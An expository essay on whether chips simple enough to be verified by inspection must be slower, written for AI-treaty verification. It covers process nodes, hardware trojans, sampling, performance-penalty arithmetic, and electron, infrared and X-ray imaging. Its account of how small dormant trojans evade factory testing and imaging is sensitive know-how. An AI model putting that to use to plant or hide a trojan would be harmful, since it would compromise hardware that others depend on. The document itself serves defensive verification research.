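# The performance cost of chips that can be verified by inspection

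## What a chip is made of and what it means to inspect one

An inspectable chip is simple enough that someone who distrusts its maker can examine the finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Such chips matter mainly for international agreements on AI. States that agree to limit how they train or run AI systems will want evidence of what the others' computers are doing, and much of that evidence would have to come from the chips themselves or from devices attached to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no known way to image a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, without destroying it. A chip that rivals can check may therefore have to be simpler, and probably slower.

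### How a chip is built

A chip begins as a flat slice of silicon crystal. Its working parts are transistors, tiny switches in the surface of the silicon. Current enters a transistor at one end (the source) and leaves at the other (the drain), and an electrode called the gate opens or closes the channel between them. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit that computes a simple function such as "A and B". Designers usually pick logic gates from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells.

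Small metal plugs called contacts rise from each transistor to the first metal layer, a sheet of insulator with fine wires running through it. More layers are stacked on top, and vertical connections called vias join each layer to the next. The lowest layers have the narrowest wires and connect neighbouring transistors, while the thick wires near the top carry power and long-distance signals. Two chips with identical transistors can compute different things if their wiring differs, so an inspector has to examine the wiring as well as the transistors.

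Design and manufacture are usually separate businesses. The British government's Council for Science and Technology (CST) compares the designer to an architect and the manufacturer to a building firm. It estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs roughly $50–100 million, while a factory costs about $20 billion. Very few of the many organisations that can afford to design a chip can therefore afford to make it, and a state that wants a trustworthy chip may well have to order it from a factory it does not control.

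Chip designers first write code that describes how data move between small stores on the chip and what operations the chip performs on them. Software turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then assigns every gate and wire a place. The result is the layout file, usually in the GDSII format. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains from a blockchain research organisation, likens this file to a giant layered image, which the factory prints one layer at a time. For each layer, the factory projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many chips at once), then etches material away or deposits more of it according to the pattern. It then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies, and each die goes on to packaging and testing. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may have access to a chip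 during packaging and testing.

### Nodes, and what recent ones have added

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named with a length such as 65 nm, 28 nm or 3 nm. That number once tracked the length of a transistor's gate, but it stopped doing so decades ago, and no feature on a "28 nm" chip needs to be 28 nanometres across. On a 65 nm process the gate can be as short as 25 nanometres, while the pitch (the distance from one line to the next) can exceed 130. Between the "5 nm" and "2 nm" nodes the number in the name falls by 60 percent, but in the industry's own roadmap the gate pitch falls by only 12 percent, from 51 to 45 nanometres, and the tightest metal pitch by a third, from 30 to 20. The pitches are therefore the useful figures for anyone who has to resolve features under a microscope.

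The leading node is the most advanced one in volume production. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC still lists processes going back to 0.18 micrometres (180 nm), so customers can still order chips made on older nodes.

Transistors have changed shape between generations as well as shrinking. They used to be flat. In a FinFET, which TSMC used from its 16 nm process to its 3 nm one, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. N2 uses a version whose channel is made of several thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets. Both designs give the gate more control over the current, but they also put structure below the surface that a view from above does not fully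 show.

Backside power delivery moves the power supply wires to the underside of the silicon, which TSMC says leaves the front free for signals. TSMC plans to introduce it with A16, the process that follows the N2 family. Intel already uses it in its Panther Lake processors, according to Wccftech's *TSMC A16 Node Promises Speed Boost*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* reports that TSMC's wires connect directly to each transistor's source and drain, while Intel's connect to a contact on the cell or transistor, which makes Intel's version cheaper. Both versions put metal on both faces of the chip, where older chips have bare silicon on one.

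AI chips carry stacked memory, a pile of memory dies joined by vertical connections, beside the processor to shorten the distance data travel. Manufacturers also put several processor dies, or chiplets, into one package and join them so closely that software treats them as one chip. A verifier then has to check several dies, perhaps from more than one untrusted manufacturer. An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* said that a package with chiplets from different vendors is largely only as secure as its least secure chiplet. Stacking is likely to go further, since Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports that TSMC plans to place one processor die on top of another in its A14 process from 2029.

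### What the verifier needs to establish

The prover is the party that must show it complies with a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) describes verification in this setting as a chip's user making claims about its activity that another party can check. Suppose a state claims that one of its data centres only runs existing AI models and trains no new ones. To support the claim, a component in the data centre could record what the machines do and sign the record with a secret key. That component is called the trusted part, because the scheme depends on it behaving as everyone believes it does. The trusted part may be an entire AI chip or a much smaller component next to it.

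Some commercial processors already contain a kind of trusted part called a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a sealed-off area that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it, and that can prove to a distant party which program is running. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current TEEs rely on an honest manufacturer. They are also secure only if nobody holding the machine attacks it physically. A cloud customer may accept both conditions, but a state checking on a rival can't accept either, because the rival has the machine and may also control the factory.

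The verifier wants to know that the chip matches an agreed design and contains nothing else. The second requirement is much harder to confirm. An inspector can confirm that a circuit is present by finding it, but to confirm that there are no extra circuits, the inspector has to examine the whole chip in enough detail to notice the smallest addition that would matter.

The verifier also needs something to compare the chip with. Comparing chips with each other can reveal one that differs from the rest, but not a change the factory made to all of them. The natural reference is the layout file, provided that the verifier can trace it back to audited design code. Factories rarely allow this. A designer needs the factory's process design kit (the rules and standard cells for that node) to produce a layout file, and factories guard these kits closely because they reveal how the process works. Flashbots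 gives 130 nm as the most advanced node with an open kit. Two states could presumably negotiate private access to a newer kit, though the factory's owner would have to consent.

### Hardware trojans and the limits of testing

A hardware trojan is a secret change to a chip's circuits. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists what an adversary might want a trojan to do: make the hardware unusable, transmit sensitive information out of it, or let it receive signals that make it operate abnormally. Each of these could wreck an AI agreement. A prover's trojan might make the trusted part under-report what a data centre computed. A verifier who helped make the chip might have planted a trojan that leaks the prover's models or shuts down the data centre in a crisis. Both sides therefore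 have reason to want the inspection, and the prover may want it as much as the verifier does.

Rekhi and colleagues identify three stages at which a trojan can be inserted: design, integration (where designers combine their own circuits with ones bought from other firms) and manufacture. On their ten-point NIST scale, the danger is 10 if all three parties collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. The ratings only rank the cases. The reasoning behind them is that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. Comparing a chip with its layout file can expose changes that the factory made, but a trojan from the design stage is already in the file, and only an audit of the design will find it. Collusion among all three parties,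 the worst case on the scale, may be closer to the normal case for a state that controls its own chip industry.

Factories test every chip by running it and checking its outputs. These tests catch defects, but they are a poor defence against a trojan that stays dormant until one particular value appears. A 64-bit trigger has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion, so a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to get through them. Requiring two such values in a row would put an exhaustive search out of reach altogether. The circuit that detects the value is also small. Flashbots estimates that a 64-bit comparison takes a little over 400 transistors, or about one in a hundred million on a chip of 40 billion. Checking outputs also misses a trojan that leaks a key through slight variations in power use, because every output stays correct. Measuring power and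 timing can help detect trojans that are always active, but it offers little against dormant ones.

### Three ways to check

Inspecting every finished chip would be the most direct approach. The verifier images each chip, compares the image with the layout file, and puts the chip into service if they match. Every chip in use has then been checked itself, so nobody has to trust the factory. The imaging has to be harmless, quick, and fine enough to show a small trojan. Chips that pass then need a seal or continuous custody, because an adversary could still swap or modify them.

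If the verifier inspects only a sample of the chips, the inspection can be destructive. A laboratory strips each sampled chip down layer by layer and photographs each layer, which gives a far more detailed picture than harmless inspection but destroys the chip. Nobody has examined the chips in service, so the assurance is statistical. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a factory that alters only some of the chips in a batch of at least 100. If the factory alters ten out of 100 and the verifier destroys 20 at random, the verifier has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If the factory alters a single chip, the chance is 20 percent, the same as the share destroyed.

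How well sampling works depends on how much hardware a cheat must alter. Harack and colleagues distinguish evasions that require changes to a broad array of hardware from those in which one modified device opens up the whole system. Sampling works well against the first kind. If a tenth of a very large batch is bad, destructively inspecting 44 chips gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip. Sampling is close to useless against a single altered chip that can read secrets from all its neighbours.

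Both checks are forms of downstream inspection, which starts from a finished chip. The alternative is to observe manufacture, using inspectors, sensors or secure records to follow the design and the wafers through the factory. In principle this works for a chip of any complexity, because nobody has to work out afterwards what was made. But it requires access to some of the world's most closely guarded industrial processes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures from design through manufacture, finds that no single one gives sufficient protection, and recommends layering several.

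### Measures of performance

How much performance an inspectable chip loses depends on the measure. *Operations per second* is the number of additions and multiplications a chip can perform each second when nothing slows it down. *Energy per operation* is the chip's power draw divided by that rate, in joules. Because a data centre's electricity supply is fixed, energy per operation often determines how much computing it can do.

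*Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second that can move between the processor and its memory. It caps the useful speed of any task that does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches:

useful speed = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

If a chip can do 100 trillion operations per second and fetch one trillion bytes per second, a task with two operations per byte runs at two trillion operations per second, or 2 percent of the chip's peak. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would do that task just as fast.

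*Cost per operation* is the price of the hardware plus the cost of the electricity it uses over its life, divided by the number of operations it performs in that time. A slow chip that is cheap to make can have a lower cost per operation than one would expect from its speed, though electricity costs can eventually cancel this advantage.

The performance penalty, k, is how many times more useful work a leading-node chip does than an inspectable one for the same power, area or money. The choice among these three can change k a great deal. If a leading chip does 100 units of work per second at 500 watts, and an inspectable chip of the same size does 10 units per second at 100 watts, then k is 10 for equal area and 2 for equal power.

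## The argument that inspectable chips must be slower

Harack and colleagues make the case in two short passages of their July 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Set out as numbered premises, it runs as follows:

1. Beyond some level of miniaturisation and complexity, nobody can inspect a finished chip without destroying it.
2. Each new process node has made chips more complex and has also brought a substantial gain in performance.
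3. A chip simple enough to inspect therefore has to forgo the gains of the more complex nodes.
4. The loss is likely to be greatest where performance has recently improved most, as in AI chips and the hardware that networks them.

Harack and colleagues first write that inspectable chips "might" be slower, then that it "stands to reason" that they will be, but they don't estimate the loss. They also don't specify where the limit in premise 1 lies. Leading chips are beyond it and single-layer chips built at much larger nodes are within it, but practically every older process a customer can still order falls between the two. Harack and colleagues leave the practical limits of inspection to future work. They deliberately chose pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make their conclusions more robust. This is sensible when planning for a treaty, but it means that premise 1 is a cautious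 assumption and may not be their best guess.

The argument also rests on two unstated assumptions, both only partly true. One is that an inspector has to see the whole circuit. The other is that the complexity that prevents inspection is also what makes the chip fast.

### How much an inspector has to see

Premise 1 is plausible if the standard is full inspection, which means comparing every transistor, wire and via on a chip with the layout file. Under a weaker standard, the inspector shows that any circuit on the chip that isn't in the published design must be smaller than a certain size, and relies on other tests to deal with circuits that small.

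Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposed a scheme of this kind that uses an infrared camera to look through the back of a chip. The camera cannot resolve details much smaller than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), so single logic gates are usually too small for it. It does show larger blocks, and Huang expects it to measure the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on a process below 10 nm.

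Self-tests are meant to detect what the camera misses. In a self-test, the chip exercises its own circuits and reports a checksum, a short number computed from many internal values. A trojan could pass the test if it included extra circuits that supply the right checksum. Huang proposes mixing values from the chip's normal operation into the checksum, so that the trojan needs additional storage for every bit it imitates. With enough bits, any trojan that passes the test would be large enough for the camera to detect. He estimates that a few bits would suffice for a 28 nm process, because the extra circuits would alter several square microns of the chip. Smaller features would require more bits. The designer may also have to measure signal delays to detect a trojan whose circuits are scattered across the chip.

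This is a rough calculation rather than a trial against a real trojan, and the margin looks thin. On a chip with 40 billion transistors in 800 square millimetres, the 400 or so transistors of a 64-bit trigger occupy about eight square microns on average. That is roughly the size of change that Huang hopes to detect at 28 nm, and a denser process would make the trigger smaller still.

The required bound on hidden circuitry depends on the threat. A trojan that secretly ran a large computation would need a large block of circuits, which even a blurred picture would show, but a trojan that leaks a secret key can be tiny. Bounding hidden circuitry is therefore better suited to verifying how much computing a chip can do than to verifying that it keeps secrets. A trusted part that signs records has to keep its signing key secret, so it needs strong self-tests as well as a picture.

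Even full inspection can miss tampering. A factory can alter a transistor's behaviour by changing its doping, the trace impurities in the silicon. Huang warns that a trojan made this way would be invisible to electron microscopes, to the X-ray method that can map a chip's transistors, and to his own camera. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds two other routes, malicious circuits bought from another firm and dies swapped during packaging, and notes that nobody can patch any of these after deployment. A verifier who could see every transistor would still need a design audit to catch the bought-in circuits and a way to test how the transistors behave.

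A treaty may also tolerate a few bad chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical agreement that requires certain features in AI chips, where the goal is to verify that "not many" of the chips at declared sites lack them. Destructive sampling can support such a claim, and premise 1 does not apply to it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests publishing the design of a small checking processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

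The level of complexity at which inspection stops working depends on the smallest trojan that would matter and on how many altered chips the agreement can tolerate. If only larger trojans matter, or the agreement can tolerate more altered chips, the verifier can use a newer process and give up less performance.

### Whether complexity is what makes chips fast

"Complexity" in premise 2 covers at least feature size, the number of layers and the number of transistors, which contribute to performance in different ways.

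Small features do cause the gains. Each time a circuit switches, it uses energy roughly in proportion to

capacitance × voltage²

where capacitance is the amount of charge the circuit holds per volt. Shrinking a circuit reduces its capacitance, and for decades engineers could lower the voltage in step. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2015), in *Verifiable ASICs*, use the resulting rule that area falls with the square of feature size and energy with the cube. Halving the features then cuts area to a quarter and energy to an eighth. If the voltage stays where it is, however, the same shrink only halves the energy. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, describe the past decade as one in which density kept rising while voltage stalled, and they add that the shrinking of transistors is now slowing too. No designer can keep this part of the gain while making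 the features easy to see, but each step is now worth less energy than the old rule implies.

Extra metal layers contribute to a chip's performance because dense transistors need a great deal of wiring. A designer with fewer layers must space the transistors further apart or accept longer routes. Either choice takes more area, and longer wires also use more energy.

Transistor count mostly rises alongside performance without causing the gains. Putting a million multipliers on one die does not make each of them use less energy. A designer could divide a large chip into ten small ones, each a tenth of the work to inspect, and lose only the time and energy needed to move data between them. This would make inspection more manageable, but the total work would stay about the same because there would be about as much silicon to inspect. Dividing the chip also would not help if its features were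 too small to see.

Regularity also makes a chip easier to inspect, so even one with a great many transistors can be fairly simple to check. AI chips repeat the same arithmetic units and memory cells many times, and an inspector can compare each copy with its neighbours. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the uniform structure of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose owner configures the logic after manufacture, may make physical inconsistencies easier to find. The owner can also switch between equivalent configurations, which makes many trojans impractical.

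### What an older process can keep

AI chips have also improved through better design, and much of that improvement does not depend on the newest process. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) explains that numbers stored in fewer bits need smaller circuits, which are faster and draw less power, though some accuracy is lost. Developers adopted 16-bit formats for training largely for this reason. The same paper credits tensor cores, circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, with large gains in speed and energy efficiency. A factory could build both low-precision circuits and tensor cores on a 28 nm process. Better software is even easier to carry over, though programmers may have to adapt it to the older chip.

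Suppose AI chips have become 100 times better, with a factor of 5 from the manufacturing process and a factor of 20 from design and software (these numbers are invented). A new chip made on the old process with all the design and software gains would be 5 times worse than a leading chip. Premise 3 is right that an inspectable chip gives up gains, but it gives up only those that came from the process.

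This weakens premise 4 for AI chips. Harack and colleagues infer that the penalty will be greatest where chips have recently improved most. But if much of that improvement came from design, a large recent gain does not imply a large loss. Their inference may be stronger for network hardware. A network device must carry data as fast as they arrive, and Petrie and Aarne report that modern controllers handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Smaller number formats reduce the traffic somewhat, but an operator with slower devices would still have to run several side by side.

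Some evidence suggests that a chip's design can matter more to performance than its manufacturing process. Davies and Sankaralingam argue in *Defying Moore* that specialised 12 nm chips can outperform 7 nm and 5 nm ones on deep learning. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) puts their advantage over general-purpose 7 nm designs at 2.5 times for running models and 2.2 times for training them. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) finds that a 12 nm accelerator from the chip company Groq often outperforms rivals with smaller features.

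These comparisons set a specialised chip against a more general one, and a firm with access to the newer process could build a specialised chip on it too. They show that a chip made on an older process can beat some newer chips, but not that older processes have no performance penalty. Specialisation could still help in practice. The Lincoln survey explains that fully custom AI chips are rare because most users need the same hardware to run several kinds of model. A state willing to give up that flexibility could recover part of the performance it lost by using an older process.

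Yu and Wentzlaff's work suggests a limit on how old a process can be for specialisation to remain worthwhile. Specialised accelerators gain their efficiency by dedicating many transistors to particular tasks, and denser processes made those transistors available. On a much older process, a designer would have to choose between large arithmetic blocks and the memory to feed them. The 12 nm results suggest that 12 nm is dense enough for specialisation to be worthwhile, but they don't show whether 90 or 180 nm is.

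### The penalty as a number

The penalty k compares a leading-node chip with an inspectable one under the same limit. To isolate the effect of the process, the chips should be equally well designed and have memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy.

When power is the limit, each chip's speed is the available power divided by the energy it uses per operation. The power is the same for both, so it cancels:

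k (power-limited) = energy per operation on the inspectable chip ÷ energy per operation on the leading chip

When area is the limit, speed depends on how many arithmetic units fit in a square millimetre and how often each one completes an operation:

k (area-limited) = ratio of densities × ratio of clock speeds

with the leading chip on top in both ratios. The example below works out both values from invented figures:

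| | Leading chip | Inspectable chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation (trillionths of a joule) | 1 | 4 |
| Arithmetic units per square millimetre | 1,000 | 50 |
| Operations per unit per second | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Speed of a 500 mm² chip (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | 25 |
| Power drawn at that speed (watts) | 1,000 | 100 |

The density ratio is 20 and the clock ratio is 2, so k is 40 for equal area. For equal power, k is 4, because the electricity that runs one leading chip would run ten inspectable ones, which together do 250 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the leading chip's rate. Matching the leading chip would take 40 inspectable chips and 4,000 watts. The penalty is close to 4 for a data centre with spare floor space and a fixed electricity supply, and close to 40 for a device that must fit in a small slot beside a processor.

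Designers can ease the power limit by using more chip area. Taylor's *A Landscape of the New Dark Silicon Design Regime* describes techniques for doing this, such as running more circuits at a lower voltage and a slower clock. Energy per operation scales with the square of voltage, so lowering the voltage by 30 percent roughly halves it. The owner of a leading chip can do the same, but silicon from an old factory may be cheap enough to make the trade more attractive there. Making the trade on the older chip lowers the power-limited k and raises the area-limited k.

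Wahby and colleagues give a far larger figure that is easy to mistake for k. They describe India's 800 nm technology as 25 years older than the state of the art and 10^8 times worse, a figure that multiplies the disadvantage in area by the disadvantage in energy. Under their square and cube rules, it corresponds to features about 40 times larger, which take 1,600 times the area and 64,000 times the energy. These factors support their warning that a trusted chip "might be orders of magnitude worse", but they reflect a 25-year gap between processes, and premise 1 does not require an inspectable chip to use a process that old.

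Harack and colleagues see two ways to avoid the penalty. Rival states could produce leading-node chips cooperatively, if they could verify the design and manufacture without exposing trade secrets. Or they could keep leading-node chips out of the trusted part, so that only the hardware doing the checking has to be inspectable.

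## What imaging experiments show about how complex an inspectable chip can be

Experiments on real chips give some idea of how complex a chip can be before inspection fails. Researchers have examined chips from 130 nm to 7 nm with electron microscopes, infrared cameras and X-rays. The best of these instruments can resolve single transistors in a 7 nm chip, but imaging a whole chip at that resolution would take thousands of years.

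### Electron microscopy on four older chips

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture from the signal that returns. It can show details a few nanometres wide. But electrons do not travel far into solid material, so a laboratory has to remove everything covering the layer it wants to photograph, which destroys the chip.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such pictures expose a trojan. The researchers used four chips that Moos had designed, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, so they had both the chips and their layout files. A red team planted the changes, and a blue team searched for them without knowing what to look for or where. Nobody can add a gate to a finished chip, so Moos edited the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains.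 Each chip then differed from its file as it would if a factory had altered the chip.

The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, 40 in all among 3,410,580 cells. Four of the ten were added cells, with logic where the file showed only filler (dummy cells that occupy unused space). The other six were replacements, such as one type of logic gate where the file showed another. An early slide in the team's presentation reverses these two numbers, but its results table gives scores out of four for added cells and out of six for replacements.

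The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until the underside of the cells was exposed. It then took several thousand overlapping photographs and stitched them into one picture per chip. Software corrected a slight distortion from the stitching, aligned the picture with the coordinates in the layout file, and cut out an image of every cell. It looked for added cells by searching the filler positions for vias, which logic cells contain, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

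| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Analysis time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The method found every change down to 40 nm but missed three replacements at 28 nm because the images were noisy. Electron microscopes can resolve much smaller features than those on a 28 nm chip, and Puschner and colleagues expect a better microscope and better software to improve the results. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms, and at 28 nm a single speck can hide a whole row of cells. The 90 nm chip produced far more false alarms than the 65 and 40 nm chips together, so feature size cannot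 be the only factor. Ruhr University Bochum suggests using a clean room and microscopes built specifically for imaging chips.

How much the three misses matter depends on the trojan. A factory that adds a trigger circuit needs dozens of extra gates, and the blue team found all 16 of the added cells. But only four of those were on the 28 nm chip, and a method that catches half of all added cells would find all four one time in 16. Replacing existing gates would be harder to detect. If each replacement at 28 nm has an even chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, ten would all escape only about once in a thousand attempts. A trojan that needs only one or two replaced gates, perhaps to weaken a random number generator, would have a good chance of escaping.

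The experiment also left most of the wiring unchecked, because the pictures covered only the lowest layers, where the cells are. If a factory had rerouted the wires above the cells without changing the cells themselves, the chip would have passed. Checking those wires requires stripping and photographing the other layers too, and modern processors have more than 15 layers of wiring.

Imaging time becomes a problem on large chips. The 28 nm chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has an area of 814 mm². At that rate, one microscope would need about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph one layer of a die that size. The number of false alarms would also grow, to roughly 300,000. The real H100 would take even longer because its features are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number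 of pixels.

A verifier that inspects only a sample of the chips could tolerate some of these imaging times. A hundred microscopes could photograph that layer in about 13 days, if a laboratory could divide the die among them. One microscope would need about 16 days per layer for a 10 mm² chip made on a 28 nm process, and less for the upper layers because their wires are thicker.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

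Huang's infrared method, IRIS, images a chip without damaging it or removing it from its circuit board. It works in a narrow range of wavelengths. Silicon is opaque to light below about 1,000 nanometres and transparent above 1,100, but an ordinary camera's sensor is also made of silicon and loses its sensitivity over the same range. At 1,000 nanometres, the sensor keeps about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and a chip 0.3 mm thick lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about a hundredth of what visible light would give, so IRIS compensates with a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds.

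Huang removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera and lit the backs of chips with 1,070-nanometre LEDs. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal nearest the transistors and returns to the camera. This works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Many modern packages do, because bare silicon sheds heat better than silicon encased in plastic.

The camera can resolve details only down to about a micron because light needs a long wavelength to pass through silicon. A typical logic gate on a 28 nm process is 0.8 microns tall. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a later post on Huang's blog, Bunnie Studios, describes an automated machine that images each square millimetre of a chip in seconds. On a 130 nm chip, each gate or filler cell appears as a separate dot, so an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On a 22 nm chip,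 a gate may be only a few pixels across. Huang estimates that an inspector can still use such an image to rule out more than a couple of dozen hidden flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. The back of that chip was unpolished, and a mirror finish would have made the image sharper.

Even a limit of a couple of dozen flip-flops may be too loose. At roughly 20 transistors each, that many flip-flops contain about 500 transistors, and a 64-bit trigger takes a little over 400. At 22 nm, the image alone would therefore not rule out the kind of trojan that ordinary testing is least able to find.

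The image also shows very little of the wiring. The lowest metal layer reflects the light and hides the layers above it, and its own wires are mostly too fine to make out. Two chips with the same gates but different connections could look identical. IRIS can still put an upper limit on the amount of hidden circuitry, because extra logic takes up space at the transistor level, which the light reaches.

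Electrical tests have to establish how the gates are connected. Most chips already contain a scan chain, a test circuit that links the chip's registers so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the logic act on it and read out the result. As with the self-tests in Huang's original proposal, a trojan would need extra gates to fake the answers, and the image limits how many it can have. Bunnie Studios suggests that a simple scan chain may be enough at 130 nm. At 22 nm, the designer may have to split the chain into segments and feed them patterns that cannot be predicted from one another, so that faking the answers takes dozens of gates. On the most advanced processes, the tests would have to force a trojan to use hundreds of gates.

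These figures are weaker evidence than the results from Bochum because they are Huang's judgements of what his images allow, and he has not reported a blind trial with planted changes or a rate of false alarms. When he published the update, he was still developing software to recognise and count gates automatically. He has suggested that lighting a chip from different angles might reveal something about structures below the resolution limit, which would help at 28 nm and smaller if it worked.

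IRIS's great advantage is its speed. At five seconds per square millimetre, imaging an 814 mm² die would take a little over an hour, so a verifier could check every chip and check it again after delivery.

### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show every layer of a chip in three dimensions. No existing X-ray lens can resolve a modern transistor, so ptychography replaces the lens with computation. The instrument shines a narrow, coherent beam (one whose waves are in step) at one spot on the sample and records the pattern that the scattered X-rays form on a detector. It then moves the sample slightly, so the next spot overlaps the last. The overlaps provide enough redundant information for an algorithm to work out what structure produced the patterns. Repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The beam has to be bright as well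 as coherent, so the best results come from synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a large building.

A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland first demonstrated this kind of imaging on a commercial chip in 2017. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) recounts that the team bought a 22 nm Intel processor for about $50 and cut out a pillar 10 microns wide. According to IEEE Spectrum, about 24 hours of measurement produced a detailed map of the pillar's wiring. The resolution was about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the smallest transistors, and it hardly improved over the next few years.

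The cause was a slight wobble in the X-ray beam. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, dealt with it by taking many very short exposures at each spot. Their software calculated where the beam had been in each exposure and added together only those that matched. The resulting image has 4-nanometre resolution and shows individual transistors in part of a commercial chip made on a 7 nm process. They collected data at 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times faster than before. A resolution element is the smallest cube that can be distinguished from its neighbours in the image.

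Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a sample less than 5 microns across, which the researchers cut from the chip with a focused ion beam and mounted on a pin. eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record* identifies the chip as an AMD processor. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours. At 14,000 elements a second, that is about two billion elements. If each is 4 nanometres a side, together they fill about 130 cubic microns, the volume of a cylinder 5 microns wide and 6.6 microns tall. The experiment shows that X-rays can resolve the parts of a 7 nm chip, but it destroyed the chip.

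Laminography, a related technique, avoids cutting out a sample. A chip is too wide for X-rays to cross from edge to edge, so the instrument tilts the chip and rotates it while the beam passes through its face at an angle. In 2019 the Swiss team used this method on a 16 nm chip. They scanned a square 0.3 mm on a side at 500-nanometre resolution in 30 hours, then zoomed in on a region 40 microns wide at 19-nanometre resolution, which took 60 hours. They also put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer and compared the file with the image. Levi and Aeppli write that the flaw was obvious, but it was a single change and the people looking for it had planted it.

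Judging by Levi and Aeppli's figures, a laboratory would have to remove a chip's package and grind away most of its silicon before scanning it by laminography, although the method is commonly called non-destructive. They give the penetration depth of their X-rays as around 30 microns, while the silicon in a finished chip can be 300 microns thick. At the tilt the team used, the beam would have to cross about 600 microns, and only around a billionth of it would come out. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, list imaging fully intact dies among the advantages of X-rays, but this presumably means thinned dies or more penetrating X-rays. They also want to reduce the dose because radiation damages the chip. A thinned chip might still run after a scan, but a verifier would want proof before relying on one.

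Turning the measurements into an image is slow too. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* describes a scan at an American synchrotron of a 25 by 93 by 4 micron piece of a 16 nm chip. The scan took 12.5 hours, and one step of the conventional reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. Newer processors would shorten this considerably. Software can also save time by assuming that the chip looks like other chips or obeys known design rules. That is sensible when looking for ordinary defects, but it could be dangerous when looking for trojans, because the software might fill gaps with what a normal chip would contain and so hide a trojan.

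### X-rays without a synchrotron

A verifier would find it much easier to use an X-ray machine in its own laboratory. Huang points out that sending a chip to a synchrotron and back gives every courier a chance to tamper with it. However, laboratory X-ray sources are far dimmer than synchrotrons, and most commercial machines resolve only 300 nanometres to a micron.

NIST has done better with a modified electron microscope, which fires electrons at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. The platinum gives off X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuit, so they cast a greatly enlarged shadow on a detector outside the vacuum chamber. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes using this microscope to image a region of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out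 of the surrounding circuit.

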